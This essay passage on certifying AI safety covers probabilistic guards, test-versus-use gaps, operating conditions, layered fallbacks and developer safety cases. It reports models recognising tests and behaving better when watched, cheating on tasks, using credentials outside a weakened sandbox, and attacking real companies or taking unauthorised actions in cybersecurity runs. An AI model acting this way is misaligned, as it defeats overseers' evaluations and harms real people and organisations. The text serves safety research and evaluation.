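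The guard has to account for uncertainty, because several explanations may fit the data so far and predict different outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows a dark shape that is a box with 95% probability and a crouching worker with 5%. Driving on has a 0.01% chance of hurting someone if the shape is a box, and a 50% chance if it is a worker. The average risk is about 2.5%. A cautious guard instead uses the most dangerous explanation that is still plausible to set an upper limit on the risk. Here that limit is 50%, so the robot stops.

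Bengio and six colleagues derived such limits mathematically in a 2024 paper. Their derivation assumes that the guard starts with a broad enough range of explanations, since it can't allow for a danger that none of them includes. The results agreed with the theory in simulations simple enough for a computer to calculate every probability exactly.

Real systems would have to approximate these probabilities with a neural network. Its estimates could be wrong, and the AI under supervision might learn to exploit the errors. The guard might also be so cautious that it blocks almost everything, as the robot would if every dark shape could be a worker. Bengio lists these among the open problems, along with turning a safety rule in ordinary language into something that can be assigned a probability. More computing power should make the estimates more accurate, which would be an exception to the usual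 worry that more powerful AI is more dangerous. But a certifier would still need evidence that the guard works.

### Whether tests resemble use

All methods based on sampling assume that the trials resemble real use. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators usually justify this assumption with a theory of cause and effect. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 56 kilometres per hour will also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces are smaller. Regulators have no comparable theory linking a language model's replies to tested prompts with its replies to new ones.

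Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy for children. A regulator writes a set of safe and dangerous requests to test it, and all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help". A model that has only learned to refuse requests with that word passes the test, but it would answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". The researchers conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. They want human approval for every high-risk use unless there is a major technical advance.

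That conclusion is too strong. The rule of three requires no theory of cause and effect if the trials are a random sample of real use. The regulator's handwritten list is not such a sample, but the company could get one by releasing the toy to a few hundred families and randomly sampling what their children ask. Some requests would probably lack the word "help", and the fault would show up.

But testers often can't get a random sample. Before release there is no real use to sample, and afterwards people change how they write as they discover what the system can do. Attackers also search for inputs that make it fail. Testers therefore need some other reason to think their results will carry over to real use. Interpretability could provide one, for instance by showing whether the toy responds to danger or only to the word "help".

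### Models that recognise tests

Tests also stop resembling real use if a system can tell the two apart and acts differently in each. Volkswagen's engine software did this because engineers programmed it to. Language models can pick up cues that distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The company said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In a sandbox that testers had deliberately weakened, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A certifier can fully rely on the lower figure only if the model behaves as well when it doesn't suspect a test.

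A model can also treat a situation as a test without writing this down, so Anthropic looked for signs in the activations, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

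A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers a single environment.

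How much suspicion weakens a test depends on how often it arises. Consider the worst case, in which a model misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real. Let s be the share of trials that it takes to be real. Only those trials can reveal a failure, so n clean trials support a failure rate in real use below

3 / (s × n)

If s is 57%, 3 million clean trials still support a rate below about two in a million. If s is 1%, the limit rises to one in 10,000, and if s is zero, no number of trials can set a limit. The calculation also assumes that the trials that arouse no suspicion otherwise resemble real use. They may not, because the situations that matter most, such as an easy opportunity to steal data, may be the ones that most resemble tests.

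Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, models treated real companies as part of an exercise and attacked them. A certifier therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that real behaviour must be somewhat worse.

Reading internal states can help because it gives testers an estimate of s that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Testers could also try to suppress the relevant activations and repeat the trials. Both approaches require a reliable way to recognise one kind of internal state when it occurs, but testers don't need to predict every activation.

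### Narrowing the operating conditions

Narrow operating conditions make sampling easier. Testers can take a random sample of conditions in the main hall, but not of everything a robot might meet in the street.

Engineers usually write the operating conditions by hand at the start of a project. They can often state a range for each quantity, but find it harder to say how that range depends on the other quantities. The delivery robot might handle a wet floor or a full load, but not both at once.

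Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, published a method in January 2026 that derives the conditions from recorded situations. Each situation is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as the wetness of the floor and the weight of the load. Around each point the method places a bell-shaped function, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. If a_i(x) is the value of the i-th function at a new situation x, the combined value is

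a(x) = 1 − (1 − a_1(x)) × (1 − a_2(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

The situation x counts as inside the operating conditions if a(x) reaches a threshold, say 0.7. Suppose two recorded situations are close to x, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest are far away. Then a(x) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so x is inside, although neither recorded situation would have been enough alone.

The engineers can also supply situations they know to be outside the region. If the combined value at one of these is too high, a program narrows the nearby functions until the value is low enough. The same data, in any order, always produce the same region, so a certifier can check the result by repeating the calculation.

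A simpler method would draw the smallest region without dents around all the recorded points, but that region can include gaps between them. If the robot's makers have recorded dry floors with a full load and wet floors with no load, the region also contains damp floors with a half load, which nobody has tried. The bell-shaped functions exclude such a gap unless there are recorded points nearby.

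Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial examples and a real aviation case. During use, a monitor can calculate a(x) and switch the system to a safe mode when the value drops too low. But a situation can be close to the recorded ones and still be dangerous. The method only identifies where the data are, so developers still have to show by other means that the system is safe there.

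This method is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model because it needs a list of measurable quantities, and no such list separates harmless prompts from dangerous ones. Two prompts can differ by one word and have very different consequences, so similarity to a recorded prompt is weak evidence that a new prompt is safe. People also value these models for doing tasks that nobody listed in advance, and strict operating conditions would remove much of that value.

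Companies can limit who can ask a model for dangerous help and on which subjects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. These restrictions still leave an enormous range of permitted prompts.

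### Pairing a complex component with a simple fallback

Engineers can also leave a complex network unverified if a simple, verified backup can take over in time and the network can't interfere with it. For the delivery robot, the backup could be a separate device that applies the brakes whenever a worker comes too close.

The arrangement can make testing far more practical even if the device isn't perfect. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the device misses one dangerous command in 100,000. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in 100 million hours. Supporting that rate by testing the whole robot would take 300 million hours without an accident. Supporting the two separate figures takes about 3,000 hours of testing the network and 300,000 trials of the device.

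Butler and Finelli's objection applies to the claim that the device fails independently of the network. If low sunlight makes the network err and also blinds the device's camera, the device may fail just when the robot needs it. Testers can't rule this out with a few thousand hours of testing. Engineers have to use the design to justify the claim of independence, for instance by giving the device a laser scanner instead of a camera.

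For AI agents built on language models, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a single guard can't be enough. Developers can't list all the ways an agent might fail, and the information needed to judge an action becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed:

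- Before the robot moves, one guard checks the plan against the request and the rules. It rejects a plan that forgets the water or disturbs someone during a rest period.
- Once sensor data arrive, another guard checks whether the robot is within its operating conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- During movement, a further guard controls the motion itself.

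If the conditions become unsuitable, the robot restricts its plan or a person takes over. Each guard assumes that the one before it has done its job. If each works 99% of the time under that assumption, all three work with a probability of

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

The whole system is therefore less reliable than any one guard, and to achieve an overall failure rate of one in a million, each guard would need a failure rate of about one in 3 million. Bensalem and colleagues say that estimating such rates is an open problem because the steps of an agent's work depend on one another and conditions change after release.

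The first of these guards is the hardest to build because it has to infer what the caregiver meant. A distance sensor can detect whether a worker is too close, but no comparably simple device can detect whether a plan respects someone's wishes or a paragraph helps a criminal. The guard is therefore likely to be another neural network, which the certifier also has to trust.

A safe fallback is also harder to find. A robot in a hall can stop. A chatbot can refuse to answer, which is usually harmless but not when someone urgently needs medical advice. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in worse condition than if it had finished.

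Fable 5.2 has a kind of fallback. According to Pogorelec, its classifiers block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). These older models are less capable, but they are neither simple nor verified. In early tests, the classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than those in Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The number of blocked requests can't confirm this because it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through.

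### Safety cases for frontier models

No single method here is enough for a powerful general-purpose model, so developers have to combine several and explain in a safety case how they fit together. In January 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposed safety case templates for such models. The paper argues that traditional safety cases assume a fixed design with known ways of failing. A language model's developers discover many of its abilities only after training, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when that model changes.

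The templates cover different kinds of claim, such as that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it stays within certain constraints. To support such claims, developers can demonstrate something directly, compare the model with an alternative, explain what causes its behaviour or estimate a risk. Comparison is useful when there is no agreed standard of correctness. A government that wants AI to assess tenders, as in the paper's case study, might ask whether the AI does worse than the people who assess them now. But those people may never have been certified, so doing no worse than they do can be a low standard.

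Evidence for a safety case can include tests, records from use, expert opinion, formal proofs and findings about a model's internal mechanisms. The paper treats internal findings as one kind of evidence among several, and a safety case can do without them if its other evidence is strong enough. It also recommends updating the case as new test results and incidents come in.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of how a developer argues in practice. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. They depend on different kinds of support:

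| Claim | Main kind of support |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | Sampled behaviour in tests |
| Known misalignment is likely to do little harm | Sampled behaviour in tests and use |
| Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments, knowledge of the training process, and an alignment assessment |
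| Severe misalignment that is unknown and limited to certain contexts is likely to do little harm | Mostly sampled behaviour |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, sandboxes and other controls outside the model |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | The same controls |
| The list of threats is sufficient | Expert judgement |
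| Deliberately planted misalignment poses little risk | Security and control over training |

Knowledge of the model's internal states matters most for the claim about pervasive misalignment, because an alignment assessment can include readings of activations as well as tests. Those readings cover selected states, such as awareness of being tested, in selected conversations. Knowing how the developers trained the model does not mean knowing which states it will enter. None of the eight claims requires predicting the model's internal state in every situation.

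Random testing detects pervasive misalignment more reliably than context-dependent misalignment. If a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, 300 random trials have about a 95% chance of revealing it, but if it misbehaves only after one particular phrase, millions of trials may not. Anthropic accordingly calls unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, while for the context-dependent kind it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This is a sensible way to deal with triggers that no test can exclude, but it makes the safeguards essential, and they are imperfect classifiers and monitors.

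The report lists several ways the argument could fail. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the tests show, recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or change suddenly in their abilities or tendencies as they grow. Any of these would weaken the evidence from sampled behaviour, which most of the argument about the models themselves depends on.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings have changed with experience. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The research organisation METR independently reviewed that report. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating for alignment risks from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI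 cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in one of these incidents, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

A safety case should respond to new evidence in this way, but a claim that risk is "low" is much harder to check than a failure rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 remains low, but writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He also agrees with the company's decision on biological weapons, but asks what test result would have changed it.
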